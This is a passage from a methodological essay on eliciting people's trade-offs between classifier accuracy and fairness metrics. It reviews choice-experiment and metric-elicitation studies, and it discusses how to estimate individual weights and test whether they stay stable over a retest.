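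Even when every combination is possible, the attributes can overlap too much. According to *The use of discrete choice experiments to inform health workforce policy*, a systematic review, the attributes in a choice experiment should be conceptually distinct and vary independently, because otherwise their estimated effects are likely to be correlated. The review found conceptual overlap in a third of the studies it covered. One team avoided this by leaving out promotion prospects, which mattered to health workers but were too close to another attribute, the chance to upgrade qualifications.

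Accuracy is a particularly awkward attribute because it is made up of the other error rates. The running example described classifiers A, B and C only by accuracy and the gap in true positive rates. These confusion matrices would fit the employer's applicants:

| Classifier | True positive rate, groups 1 and 2 | Gap | False positive rate, both groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% and 82% | 12 | 10% | 90% |
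| B | 93% and 86% | 7 | 20% | 84% |
| C | 92% and 90% | 2 | about 20% | 84% |
| Another version of B | 77% and 70% | 7 | 10% | 84% |

The two versions of B have the same accuracy and the same gap, but one accepts twice as many unqualified applicants as A does, and the other rejects many more qualified ones. A person who sees only accuracy and the gap has to guess which kind of error makes B less accurate. If the guess changes between sessions, the answer may change too, even though the person's weights have not.

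### How far apart, and how many pairs

A researcher learns little from a pair if the answer is obvious. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that researchers with a reasonable advance guess at the weights can get more precise estimates by pairing options of similar utility. In the logit model, the information in one choice is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared differences in the metrics, where p is the probability of choosing a given option. The best pairs therefore have large differences whose effects on utility nearly cancel. Doubling both differences between A and B would quadruple the squared differences but raise p only from 60% to 69%, so a choice would be about three and a half times as informative.

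The formula assumes that people keep weighing both metrics as the differences grow, but they may ignore one metric if the difference in the other is overwhelming. Ashaye and colleagues worried that survival would decide every choice, so they never let the two treatments in a pair differ by more than ten months, although survival times ranged from 30 to 90 months across the survey. Only 8 of the 201 patients chose by a single attribute throughout. A survey on classifiers could similarly limit the difference in accuracy within each pair.

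The number of metrics also matters. Bliemer and Rose (2021), in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, review several studies in which more attributes meant noisier choices. Health surveys typically use four to six attributes, according to *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*. That study covered fourteen, so each pair showed only four. Bliemer and Rose point out that each choice between such partial profiles gives less information, so the survey needs more choices or more people.

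People tire of long surveys. The hepatitis researchers calculated that they needed at least twelve pairs, which would have taken each health worker more than half an hour, so they split the pairs between two groups. This works for estimating average weights, but not each person's own. Srivastava and colleagues instead used a computer to choose each question to be as informative as possible given the previous answers. In simulations, about 20 such questions were enough to identify which of four fairness criteria a person followed, compared with at least 600 randomly chosen ones.

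Adaptive questions can make stability harder to measure. A person who answers one early question differently at the retest will see different questions from then on, so few pairs may occur in both sessions. A researcher would need to add some fixed pairs that everyone sees both times.

### A survey of 837 crowdworkers

Yokota and Nakao ran the closest thing to a full choice experiment on fairness metrics. They recruited 1,100 US crowdworkers in December 2022 and removed 263, mostly for failing attention checks. Each of the remaining 837 saw twenty tables of ten job applicants. Each table listed every applicant's race (Black or White), job expertise (high or low), whether an employer had hired them, and whether each of two invented models predicted that they would be hired. Participants chose which model they thought was better. To keep the task manageable, the researchers let the models differ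 on only two applicants, who were picked at random and highlighted. Both models were correct on the other eight.

They then fitted a logit model with seven weights to each person's twenty choices. Four weights were for accuracy, true positive rate, specificity and precision. Two were for disparate impact and equal opportunity, both ratios of the rate for Black applicants to the rate for White applicants. The seventh was for what they called counterfactual fairness, the share of all applicants who had high expertise and a positive prediction. This measure is higher when a model favours expertise, but it would not change if the model treated two low-expertise applicants of different races differently.

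To compare people, Yokota and Nakao divided each person's weights by the largest absolute value among them and grouped the results into five clusters.

| Cluster | People | Pattern of weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | High on specificity, low on precision; nothing marked on fairness |
| B | 368 | High on precision, low on specificity; nothing marked on fairness |
| C | 41 | High on equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness, low on disparate impact |
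| D | 29 | Low on equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness |
| E | 22 | High on disparate impact and specificity, low on equal opportunity |

The table follows the paper's results section. The discussion swaps clusters A and B, so that A favours precision. Under either labelling, the two largest clusters contain 89% of participants, and neither shows a marked preference about fairness. Yokota and Nakao concluded that many people are more interested in performance than in fairness, and that developers may need to explain to them why fairness matters.

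By contrast, Srivastava and colleagues had found that the answers of 80% of their 100 participants in a crime scenario, and 73% of another 100 in a skin cancer scenario, fitted demographic parity. This criterion requires equal selection rates, which corresponds to a disparate impact of 1. But they asked participants which of two algorithms was more discriminatory, not which was better, and the two always had equal accuracy. People may notice unequal selection rates when asked about discrimination and still give them little weight when choosing a model. Their method also could only select from a short list of criteria and could not estimate how much accuracy a person would give up.

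Yokota and Nakao's earlier survey used rankings instead of pairs. They randomly assigned 739 crowdworkers to four stakeholder roles and had them rank five models. The estimated priorities suited each role, and telling people about the other stakeholders did not change those priorities. One ranking of five models implies ten pairwise preferences, so each screen yields more data than a single pair would, but the ten preferences are not independent.

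### What the twenty questions can identify

Yokota and Nakao acknowledge that some of their metrics overlap. They do not work out how much this limits their results, but their published design is simple enough that a reader can do so by listing the cases.

On each of the two highlighted applicants, one model is right and the other is wrong. Either one model makes both errors, or each makes one. The employer may have hired both applicants, only one, or neither. Suppose the employer hired five of the ten applicants overall. The table shows model 1's lead over model 2 in each case, in percentage points. Swapping the models reverses the signs.

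| Highlighted applicants | Errors | True positive rate | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hired | Model 2 makes both | +40 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| One hired | Model 2 makes both | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Neither hired | Model 2 makes both | 0 | +40 | +29 | +20 |
| Both hired | One each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One hired | Model 1 rejects the hired applicant, model 2 accepts the other | −20 | +20 | +17 | 0 |
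| Neither hired | One each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No participant ever had to choose between a model with better specificity and one with better precision, however many applicants the employer hired. Only false positives lower specificity, and precision is 100% when there are none. Whenever the two models differed in false positives, one of them had none, so it was ahead on both metrics.

When every question has the same number of hired applicants, accuracy adds no information beyond the true positive rate and specificity. With five hired, accuracy is half the true positive rate plus half the specificity. Raising the weight on accuracy by 0.10 and lowering the other two weights by 0.05 each would leave every predicted choice unchanged, so no number of answers could determine the three weights. If the number hired varies between questions, the answers can in principle separate the weights, but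 only weakly.

The two large clusters differ mainly in their weights on specificity and precision, which the questions hardly distinguish. Consider someone who simply prefers the model with fewer errors, with a weight of 0.10 on accuracy and zero on everything else. Compare this person with two people who seem to have opposite tastes. All three care equally about the true positive rate, once accuracy is split into its parts. One of the other two has weights of 0.15 on specificity and −0.12 on precision, and the other has −0.05 and 0.12. The logit model gives these probabilities of choosing model 1:

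| Highlighted applicants and errors | Counts errors | Favours specificity | Favours precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hired, model 2 makes both errors | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| One hired, model 2 makes both errors | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Neither hired, model 2 makes both errors | 88% | 93% | 81% |
| One hired, one error each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In twenty random questions, about six would be of the kind in the second row and about two of the kind in the third. The people with opposite weights would differ by less than one expected choice over the whole survey. A single slip can therefore decide which metric an error-counter appears to favour. A slip in a question where neither applicant was hired will tend to suggest precision, while a slip in a question with one hired applicant will suggest specificity.

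When two metrics move together, choices reveal their combined effect much better than their separate effects. Estimates for people with identical weights will then scatter, with one weight too high and the other too low, and a clustering program can split the scatter into two opposite groups. Other details of the results fit this explanation: the two clusters are almost equal in size, and membership had little to do with income, education, race, age or politics. Yokota and Nakao also remark that people in both clusters want fewer false positives. These details don't prove that the two groups have the same weights. Simulating 837 people with identical weights and putting their answers through the same analysis would show how large a split the design produces on its own. Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar check with simulated participants who answered at random, and found that they were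 not very likely to be matched to demographic parity.

The design also leaves out the trade-off of most interest here, between accuracy and equal opportunity. The two models differ in accuracy only when one of them makes no errors, and that model has equal true positive rates in both groups. But disparate impact can conflict with accuracy, as it does for the employer with 400 applicants.

### Ratios and rescaled weights

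Even people with strong views on fairness could seem indifferent under Yokota and Nakao's coding. Their two group metrics are ratios with an ideal value of 1, but under a linear weight a higher ratio always counts as better or always counts as worse. Suppose three of the five hired applicants are White and two are Black. A model that wrongly rejects one of the Black applicants has an equal opportunity ratio of 0.5, and a model that wrongly rejects one of the White applicants has a ratio of 1.5. With a positive weight, the second model scores higher on fairness than a model that classifies everyone correctly.

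Suppose a participant wants the groups to have equal true positive rates. They would prefer a model with a ratio of 1 over one with a ratio of 0.5, which suggests a positive weight, but also over one with a ratio of 1.5, which suggests a negative weight. Over many questions these preferences largely cancel, and the estimated weight comes out near zero. The lack of a marked fairness preference among 89% of participants could therefore reflect indifference, or a wish for parity that the formula cannot represent.

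Dividing each person's weights by the largest in absolute value removes differences in scale, which makes trade-off ratios easier to compare, but it also removes the evidence of how consistently each person answered. Weights of 4, 2 and −1 become 1, 0.5 and −0.25, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, which might come from someone who answered almost at random. Even someone who answers twenty comparisons by tossing a coin will nearly always end up with some non-zero weights, and after the division the largest of these is 1 or −1. That person then counts as much in the cluster averages as someone who answered consistently.

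If overlap inflates someone's weight on specificity, dividing by that weight also shrinks their fairness weights towards zero. Differences in units can shrink them too. One error can change a ratio by 0.5 but specificity by only 0.2. If both changes matter equally to a person, their weight on the ratio will be less than half their weight on specificity.

### A design that separates the weights

A better survey would start with fewer metrics. With the employer's 400 applicants, a researcher could keep the overall true positive rate at 90% and vary only the gap between the groups' true positive rates and a false positive rate that is the same in both groups. Accepting 94 qualified applicants from group 1 and 41 from group 2 gives a gap of 12 points. Accepting 92 and 43 gives a gap of 6, and accepting 90 and 45 closes it. Accuracy and overall precision then depend only on the false positive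 rate, so a single weight covers all three. The researcher could not learn which of the three people care about, but would avoid estimating separate weights from answers that cannot distinguish them.

Each pair can then test one trade-off. For example, one classifier might have a gap of 12 points and a false positive rate of 10%, while the alternative has a gap of 6 points and a rate of 12%. A person who chooses the alternative values a one-point reduction in the gap more than a reduction of a third of a point in the false positive rate. If the same person keeps the first classifier when the alternative has a gap of 6 points and a rate of 18%, they value a one-point reduction in the gap less than a reduction of 1.33 points in the false positive rate.

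Hiranandani and colleagues use the same principle for larger problems. They first compare classifiers that treat all groups alike, so that fairness cannot affect the answer, and estimate the weights on the different errors. Next they estimate the weights on the gaps between groups, and finally the trade-off between errors and gaps. Their method works with any number of groups, but they developed it for an abstract respondent who applies a consistent metric with some noise. People may not find every question meaningful.

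For fairness metrics, the coding should measure distance from parity. Hiranandani and colleagues use the absolute difference between two groups' rates, so a gap of 12 points counts the same whichever group is ahead. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for metrics that include squared gaps. With squared gaps, narrowing a gap from 12 points to 7 counts about twice as much as narrowing it from 7 to 2, while with absolute gaps the two count equally. A researcher who suspects that people object more when a disadvantaged group falls behind could give each direction its own weight. Neither absolute nor squared gaps suit people who ignore any gap below some threshold.

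Bliemer and Rose recommend estimating a constant for one side to capture any habit of choosing the option on the left. Yokota and Nakao's formula includes a constant, but it is the same for both models and cancels out.

Finally, the survey should contain a dominated pair in which both classifiers have the same gap. For the employer's applicants, one classifier could have true positive rates of 94% and 82% and a false positive rate of 10%, while the other has true positive rates of 92% and 80% and a false positive rate of 14%. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* reports that repeated and dominated pairs are the two most common checks of this kind.

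Some people will fail the check through noise alone. *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences*, a study of newborn screening, used its logit model to predict how many would. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, an Australian survey, 91% of 161 respondents passed. The survey kept the other 9% in the analysis because random utility theory allows for such answers, and removing them made no difference to the estimates. A study of stability has another reason to keep people who fail. Their choices are likely to be the noisiest, so excluding them would tend to raise the agreement rate at a retest without making anyone's weights more stable.

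## Estimating one person's weights and their margin of error

Researchers can estimate one person's weights from their choices in two main ways. In choice experiments, they usually fit a logit model to all the answers, which gives each weight a margin of error. With metric elicitation algorithms, they use each batch of answers to narrow the range of possible weights. The logit model allows for random errors in a person's choices, but it needs many choices. The algorithms need only a few, but they can't easily recover from a wrong answer.

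### Fitting a logit model to twenty choices

Suppose a person answers 20 questions, each about two classifiers that differ by one unit on a single metric, and picks the better classifier 15 times. If w is the weight on the metric, the logit model puts the chance of picking the better classifier at p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w)). The probability of the whole set of answers, or the likelihood, is then

p¹⁵ × (1 − p)⁵.

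The maximum likelihood estimate is the weight that makes this number as large as possible. The peak is at p = 0.75, which gives a weight of ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or 1.10. One more choice of the better classifier would have raised the estimate to 1.39, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.85.

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if someone with fixed weights took the survey many times. It is roughly one over the square root of the total information, to which each choice adds p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two classifiers on the metric. If the true weight is 1 and the difference is 1, p is 0.73 and each choice adds 0.197. Twenty choices add 3.93, so the standard error is about 0.50. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so an estimate of 1 would have an interval from about 0 to 2. The person's weight on the metric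 could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate.

The most informative difference for this person is about 2.4 units, which lowers the standard error to 0.34. Reducing it further requires more choices, and halving it takes four times as many.

Trade-off ratios are harder to estimate because they depend on two uncertain weights. If the person with weights of 0.10 on accuracy and 0.20 on narrowing the gap chose ten times between A and B and ten times between A and C, the standard errors would be about 0.25 for accuracy and 0.20 for the gap, at least as large as the weights. An accuracy weight of zero would be well within the margin of error, so the choices would put no upper limit on the ratio of the gap weight to the accuracy weight. These pairs provide especially little information because both involve the same six-point loss of accuracy and the utility differences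 are small compared with the noise.

### When the answers fit perfectly

If the person picks the better classifier all 20 times, the likelihood is p²⁰, where p is the modelled probability of picking the better one. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the weight grows, so there is no finite estimate. With several metrics, the same happens whenever some set of weights gives the chosen classifier the higher utility in every pair, because multiplying those weights by any number above 1 makes every answer more probable. Statisticians call this perfect separation. Software may report very large weights with even larger standard errors.

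Maximum likelihood therefore fails for the most consistent respondents, who are of particular interest in a study of stability. Their answers still limit their possible trade-off ratios. Someone who prefers B to A has a ratio above 1.2. If they also refuse to give up ten points of accuracy to narrow the gap by four, their ratio is below 2.5. Any ratio between these limits fits both answers perfectly. A penalty on large weights would produce a finite estimate, but the strength of the penalty would then determine the scale of the weights.

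Perfect separation does not prove that a person has consistent preferences. In 1965, the engineer Thomas Cover published a theorem that counts how many patterns of answers some set of weights can fit without error. For 20 pairs and seven weights, the number is

2 × (1 + 19 + 171 + 969 + 3,876 + 11,628 + 27,132) = 87,592

out of 1,048,576 possible patterns. About 8% of people who answered by tossing a coin would therefore look perfectly consistent. The count assumes points in general position, which here means that the metric differences in any seven pairs are linearly independent. This is only roughly applicable to Yokota and Nakao's survey, which had 20 questions and seven weights but often repeated the same differences.

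If a person chooses by coin toss, the chance that some set of seven weights fits every choice falls from one half with 14 pairs of classifiers to less than one in 100,000 with 40.

### Borrowing from other people's answers

Researchers can get steadier estimates by pooling answers across people. The simplest approach fits one set of weights to everybody. A mixed logit model instead assumes that people's weights follow a distribution, often a normal one, and estimates its mean and spread. Hierarchical Bayes methods estimate this distribution together with each person's weights, so each person's estimate combines their own answers with what is typical of the group.

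Suppose the weights in a group have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and one person's answers give an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. The two sources are equally precise, so the combined estimate is halfway between them, at 1.0, and its standard error falls to about 0.35. If the person's answers are perfectly separable, the group's distribution also keeps the estimate finite.

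This extra precision comes from other people's answers, which can mislead a researcher looking for change. Suppose that at a retest the estimate from the person's own answers falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The combined estimate falls only from 1.0 to 0.5. Pooling each session separately would therefore hide half the change, whether it came from new weights or from noise. The fewer questions each person answers, the more strongly the method pulls both sessions' estimates towards the group mean.

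A pooled model can also fail to describe anyone in the group. If half the group has a weight of 1 on a metric and the other half has −1, a normal distribution centered on the average puts most people near zero, a weight that no one holds. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) raises this problem for an earlier survey on which patients should receive kidneys. Freedman and colleagues had pooled all the respondents' choices to estimate a single score for each type of patient. Their method assumes that people's preferences are similar enough for one utility function, but the answers varied greatly.

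Surveys on fairness criteria have pooled answers in a similar way. Telukunta (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, estimated public preferences from 85 people's opinions of a program that predicts whether a kidney offer will be accepted. Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, asked 83 people to rate another kidney tool from 1 to 7 on fairness by age, gender and race. They estimated one set of weights on three criteria: similar predictions across groups, similar predictions after taking the surgeon's decision into account, and similar decisions after taking the prediction into account. The weights were 0.14, 0.44 and 0.42 for race, and 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40 for gender.

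Telukunta and colleagues also tested their algorithm on simulated people. When everyone cared only about the first criterion, the algorithm gave it a weight of about 0.95. But when a third of the simulated people favoured each criterion, the criterion it identified as preferred changed from run to run, because several sets of weights fitted about equally well. The pooled weights were unstable even though each simulated person's preferences stayed the same. If the real participants were divided in a similar way, some of the difference between the race and gender weights could have the same cause.

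### Searching for a weight with pairwise questions

Metric elicitation avoids pooling by choosing each person's questions based on their earlier answers. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) starts with a linear metric that has one weight on true positives and one on true negatives. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so they can be scaled to add up to 1.

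Take a doctor who gives weight a to each healthy patient cleared and 1 − a to each cancer caught. A model estimates the probability q that a patient has cancer. On average, flagging the patient is worth (1 − a) × q and clearing them is worth a × (1 − q). Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − a) × q ≥ a × (1 − q), that is, when q ≥ a.

The doctor's weight is therefore also their ideal decision threshold. If a is 0.2, the doctor considers one missed cancer as bad as four false alarms, and wants the classifier to flag everyone with a risk of at least 20%. An algorithm can find the weight by offering classifiers that differ only in their thresholds and looking for the doctor's favourite.

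As the threshold increases from 0 to 1, the classifier's value to the doctor rises to a single peak at *a* and then falls. The algorithm divides the range into quarters and asks four questions, comparing 0 with 0.25, 0.25 with 0.5, 0.5 with 0.75, and 0.75 with 1. It keeps the lower half of the range if the doctor's favourite is 0 or 0.25, the middle half if it is 0.5, and the upper half otherwise. It then asks four more questions about the remaining range. At a tolerance of 0.05, it stops after five halvings, or 20 questions, when the range is 1/32 wide, and returns the midpoint.

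The table follows a doctor with a weight of 0.2 who makes no mistakes. For simplicity, it assumes that patients' estimated risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A classifier then loses value in proportion to the squared distance between its threshold and 0.2, so the doctor always prefers the classifier whose threshold is closer to 0.2.

| Round | Range at the start | Favourite threshold | Range kept |
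|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.156 to 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.188 to 0.219 |

The estimate is 0.203. Doubling its precision would take only four more questions, and Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can make the number of questions grow more slowly as precision increases.

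The tolerance limits the error in the weight, not in the trade-off ratio. If the final range is 0.344 to 0.375, the doctor would accept between 1.7 and 1.9 false alarms to catch one more cancer. If the range is 0.016 to 0.047, which is equally wide, the doctor would accept between 20 and 63.

### What one wrong answer does

Now suppose the same doctor mistakenly picks 0.5 over 0.25 in the first round. The algorithm keeps the range from 0.25 to 0.75, which excludes the true weight, and never reconsiders the values it dropped. Even if the doctor answers correctly from then on, by picking the lowest threshold offered each time, the estimate will be 0.266. That implies 2.8 false alarms per missed cancer instead of 4. A doctor with a weight of 0.14, or about six false alarms per missed cancer, would get the same estimate after the same mistake.

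Some wrong answers are harmless. In the first round, once the doctor has preferred 0.25 to both of its neighbours, the other two answers make no difference. But if each answer has a 90% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 12% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 57% and would require 60 questions. This assumes that people answer afresh each time instead of remembering their earlier choice.

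Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers only when the values of two classifiers differ by less than a fixed threshold. Under this assumption, the search stays close to the best classifier, because a mistake can happen only when the two options are almost equally good. The possible error in the weight grows with the square root of the threshold. Hiranandani uses one noise model for all the elicitation procedures in a later overview.

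Logit noise has no such safe zone. Mistakes become rarer as the utility difference grows, but they are always possible, so the slip between 0.25 and 0.5 could happen. Near-ties are also a bigger problem, because the search is designed to produce them. In the table's example, the difference in value between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 is about 600 times that between the thresholds of 0.188 and 0.203 in the final round. If the doctor answers the first of these questions correctly 90% of the time under logit noise, they will answer the last one correctly just 50.1% of the time. The algorithm would still report a range 0.03 wide, even though the final answers were nearly random.

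More precision therefore takes many more questions under logit noise. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) derived how many for a related problem, how far apart a classifier's scores for similar people may be. People say whether particular score gaps are acceptable, and their answers follow a logistic model. In the worst case, the number of questions needed to adjust the scores by at most a fraction α more than necessary grows with 1/α². Doubling the precision then takes four times as many questions, whereas the noise-free search needs only four extra questions.

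A researcher could fit a logit model to the answers the search collects, so that one mistaken answer doesn't decide the result. This works only if the answers contain some inconsistency, because answers that all fit a single weight are perfectly separable, and maximum likelihood then can't estimate the scale.

### Adding fairness to the search

The 2020 method of Hiranandani and colleagues extends the search to fairness between groups. For an accept-or-reject decision and two groups, it gives each classifier a cost:

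cost = (1 − λ) × (m₁ × false negative rate + m₂ × false positive rate) + λ × (v₁ × gap in false negative rates + v₂ × gap in false positive rates).

The misclassification weights m₁ and m₂ measure how bad each kind of error is overall. The violation weights v₁ and v₂ measure how bad it is for the groups' error rates to differ. The trade-off parameter λ runs from 0, where only overall errors count, to 1, where only the differences between groups count. The squares of the weights in each pair add up to 1, because only the ratios matter.

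The employer's classifier A has overall false negative and false positive rates of 10% and a 12-point gap in false negative rates (equal in size to the gap in true positive rates). If the misclassification weights are 0.8 on false negatives and 0.6 on false positives, and all the violation weight is on false negatives, A has an error penalty of 14 and a gap penalty of 12. Classifier C has a false negative rate of 8.7%, a false positive rate of about 20% and a 2-point gap, so its error penalty is 18.9 and its gap penalty is 2. C has the lower total penalty if λ is above about 0.33, and A does if λ is below that.

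The algorithm first finds the misclassification weights, using classifiers that treat both groups alike. To find the violation weights, it runs two searches, with one group's classifier fixed to accept everyone in the first and reject everyone in the second. Fixing that classifier determines which group has the higher rate of each error, so the absolute gaps become simple differences. To find λ, the algorithm compares classifiers that decide by coin toss in one group and make at least as many errors of each kind in the other.

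These questions are mathematically convenient, but a job applicant would find some of them odd. Few people have thought about how to choose between two classifiers that are both worse than a coin toss. Even if an applicant's answers were consistent, applying the resulting λ to realistic classifiers would require a further assumption.

For two groups and a tolerance of 0.05, the method needs four searches of 20 questions each. The published procedure runs each of the first three searches four times, for a total of about 260 questions. Errors also carry over from one part to the next. The error bound for λ, the parameter that describes the trade-off between performance and fairness, contains a term that grows with the fourth root of the threshold below which answers are unreliable. Making that threshold 16 times smaller only halves the term, so λ has a weaker guarantee than the misclassification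 weights.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents, using 100 randomly generated metrics for each combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, and recovered weights close to the true ones. On each of four real data sets, the recovered metrics ranked 100 classifiers almost exactly as the true metrics did, while standard metrics matched the true rankings less closely. This shows that the algorithm works for someone who has a fixed metric and applies it reliably. Their later quadratic method, for squared gaps, depends even more on reliable answers because it searches within small neighbourhoods where the classifiers are all similar.

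### The ten people who tried it

The ten volunteers in the 2022 cancer study by Ali and colleagues used the linear search and did not weigh fairness. All were between 25 and 28 and had a university education, and half knew nothing about machine learning. The researchers built real classifiers from breast cancer records by varying the threshold of a single model.

The estimated weights on clearing healthy patients ranged from 0.031 to 0.359. The person with the lowest weight would accept 31 false alarms to catch one more cancer, while the person with the highest would accept fewer than two. Six of the ten people had estimates of 0.125 or 0.141, which are adjacent values on the algorithm's grid.

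The fifteen check questions followed the search without a break, and the participants did not know that the search had ended. The estimated metrics predicted 73% to 100% of each person's answers to these questions, but fifteen questions can't measure this accuracy very precisely. If a metric predicted 13 of someone's answers, or 87%, its long-run rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

A rough calculation suggests that the baseline missing from the study could have scored nearly as well. If risks are again assumed to be spread evenly, and each check question compares two thresholds drawn at random, using a weight of 0.141 for everybody would match 96% of the choices of a noise-free person with a weight of 0.031, and 78% of those of one with a weight of 0.359. Risk estimates for real cancer patients are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so the baseline's true score could be quite different.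 But the calculation shows that high scores are possible without measuring anyone's weight accurately.

Predicting a participant's new choices a few minutes later also doesn't test whether their weights would be the same in a later session. A participant might settle on a rule early in the session, such as always avoiding the classifier that misses more cancers, and follow it for the rest of the session. The metric would then predict their answers well, even if they would choose a different rule the following week. But someone with stable weights whose choices are very noisy would get a low prediction score.

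Random check questions might miss a change in a person's weights even if the researchers asked them a week later. Suppose the person's weight fell from 0.141 to 0.031, so that they would accept 31 false alarms, rather than six, to avoid one missed cancer. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the old metric would still predict 96% of their choices. To detect the change, the researchers would need to ask about pairs of classifiers that the old and new metrics rank differently.

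Later work has extended the algorithms but added no evidence from people. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds features such as price and speed to the metric. Its algorithm estimates the weight on each feature relative to the weight on accuracy for one class. It needed 120 questions for two classes and two extra features, and 200 for three classes and three extra features. It recovered the weights almost exactly, but the data and the respondents were synthetic. Bhateja and colleagues warn that real users may be unsure of their preferences, and suggest surveying them first so that they think about what matters to them.

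In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) designed a search to measure how much precision a user would give up to have the right answer included, when a classifier can give several possible answers if it is unsure. They doubt that non-experts can easily compare tables of proportions, so each question shows two classifiers' predictions for a few real cases, at most 12 in their tests. They chose the cases so that each question would halve the remaining range, which makes the later questions near-ties here too. They tested the search on a simulated user and name experiments with real users as the obvious next step. Ali and colleagues' ten volunteers still appear to be the only people who have tried metric elicitation in a published study, and none of them answered a question about fairness between groups.

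## Running a retest and separating noise from changed weights

A person with fixed weights will still reverse some answers at a retest. To tell these reversals from a change in weights, a researcher needs to know how often the same people contradict themselves within minutes. A good retest therefore repeats some pairs of classifiers within each session as well as after a delay.

### The procedure

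The researcher first chooses which pairs to repeat. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) has the closest existing design. It asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated six pairs. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the next two, the features split two against two and the other four were equal. In the hardest two, the features split four against four. The team chose these six from 17 candidates after a pilot with 67 people, to get pairs that divided people to different degrees.

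A survey on classifiers can mix close and clear pairs in the same way. In the running example, A against B is close and A against C is clearer. A dominated pair should be clear to almost everyone. Choices between close options respond most to a change in weights. Clear pairs show how often people make mistakes when they have no real doubt.

Each replicated pair then appears twice in the session, with many other pairs in between. The researcher shuffles the sides and the order of the metrics each time, which makes the repetition harder to notice and keeps a habit from being mistaken for a preference. Someone who always picks the classifier on the left would make the same choice 100% of the time if the sides never changed, but only 50% of the time if the sides were random. In *Testing the consistency of preferences in discrete choice experiments* (2021), people made the same choice about 69%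 of the time when the options changed position. The researcher should use the same shuffling rule within and between sessions, because otherwise the habit would lower one agreement rate but not the other.

Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, explain that people remember their answers if the delay before the retest is too short, while outside events may change their views if it is too long. They repeated a survey on wind farms after eleven months, during which the 2008 financial crisis happened. To check for such influences, they asked people at the retest whether their finances had changed (25% said yes) and whether they had dealt with the topic of wind power since the first survey (58% had).

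In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen repeated a survey on apple purchases after two weeks, a gap chosen to leave less time for outside events. They told participants that the second questionnaire would resemble the first, but not that it was identical, and placed the 12 choices near the end of 127 questions. Afterwards, 68% of participants did not know whether they had changed any answers. Between two surveys on classifiers, participants might read a news story about a biased hiring tool or have a job application rejected. Such events can give them good reasons to change their weights, so a researcher should ask about them at the retest.

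In the second session, the same people answer the same replicated pairs, again twice each. Many people won't come back. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, surveyed 1,000 Swiss residents about water pollution. Only 304 completed the retest after six months, and 245 the one after two years. Those who returned had similar incomes and education to those who didn't, but in a statistical model of who returned, unmeasured traits linked to returning were also linked to a lower willingness to pay for clean water. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* also reports a significant selection problem in a six-month retest. Researchers can also compare how often the people who returned and the people who dropped out contradicted themselves on the replicated pairs in the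 first session. If those who returned did so less often, the retest will make the whole sample look more consistent than it is.

### Agreement within and between sessions

Suppose 100 people complete this procedure with six replicated pairs and a two-week delay. They give the same answer to a replicated pair 85% of the time within a session and 78% of the time between sessions. Their weights have little time to change within a session, so the 15% disagreement there estimates the noise. The 22% disagreement between sessions includes the same noise plus the effect of any change in the weights, so the difference of seven percentage points is the evidence of change.

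Agreement of 78% after two weeks would be hard to interpret alone. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated a choice moments later in surveys on political topics, and people picked the same option only about 75% of the time. Compared with that figure, 78% would not suggest any change. Clayton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the disagreement, including misreading, errors in recording an answer and deliberate randomising. The researcher does not need to know which of these caused the disagreement, as long as it is equally common in both sessions.

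The size of the drop has an exact meaning. If a person chooses C over A with probability p in the first session and q in the second, the average of the two within-session agreement rates, minus the between-session rate, is

½[p² + (1 − p)²] + ½[q² + (1 − q)²] − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

The drop is thus the average squared change in choice probabilities. In the example it is 0.07, which would happen if people had a 92% chance of choosing their favourite in every pair, and that favourite changed in the second session for one pair in ten. Small changes are hard to detect because they are squared. If every choice probability moved by ten percentage points, agreement would drop by only one point.

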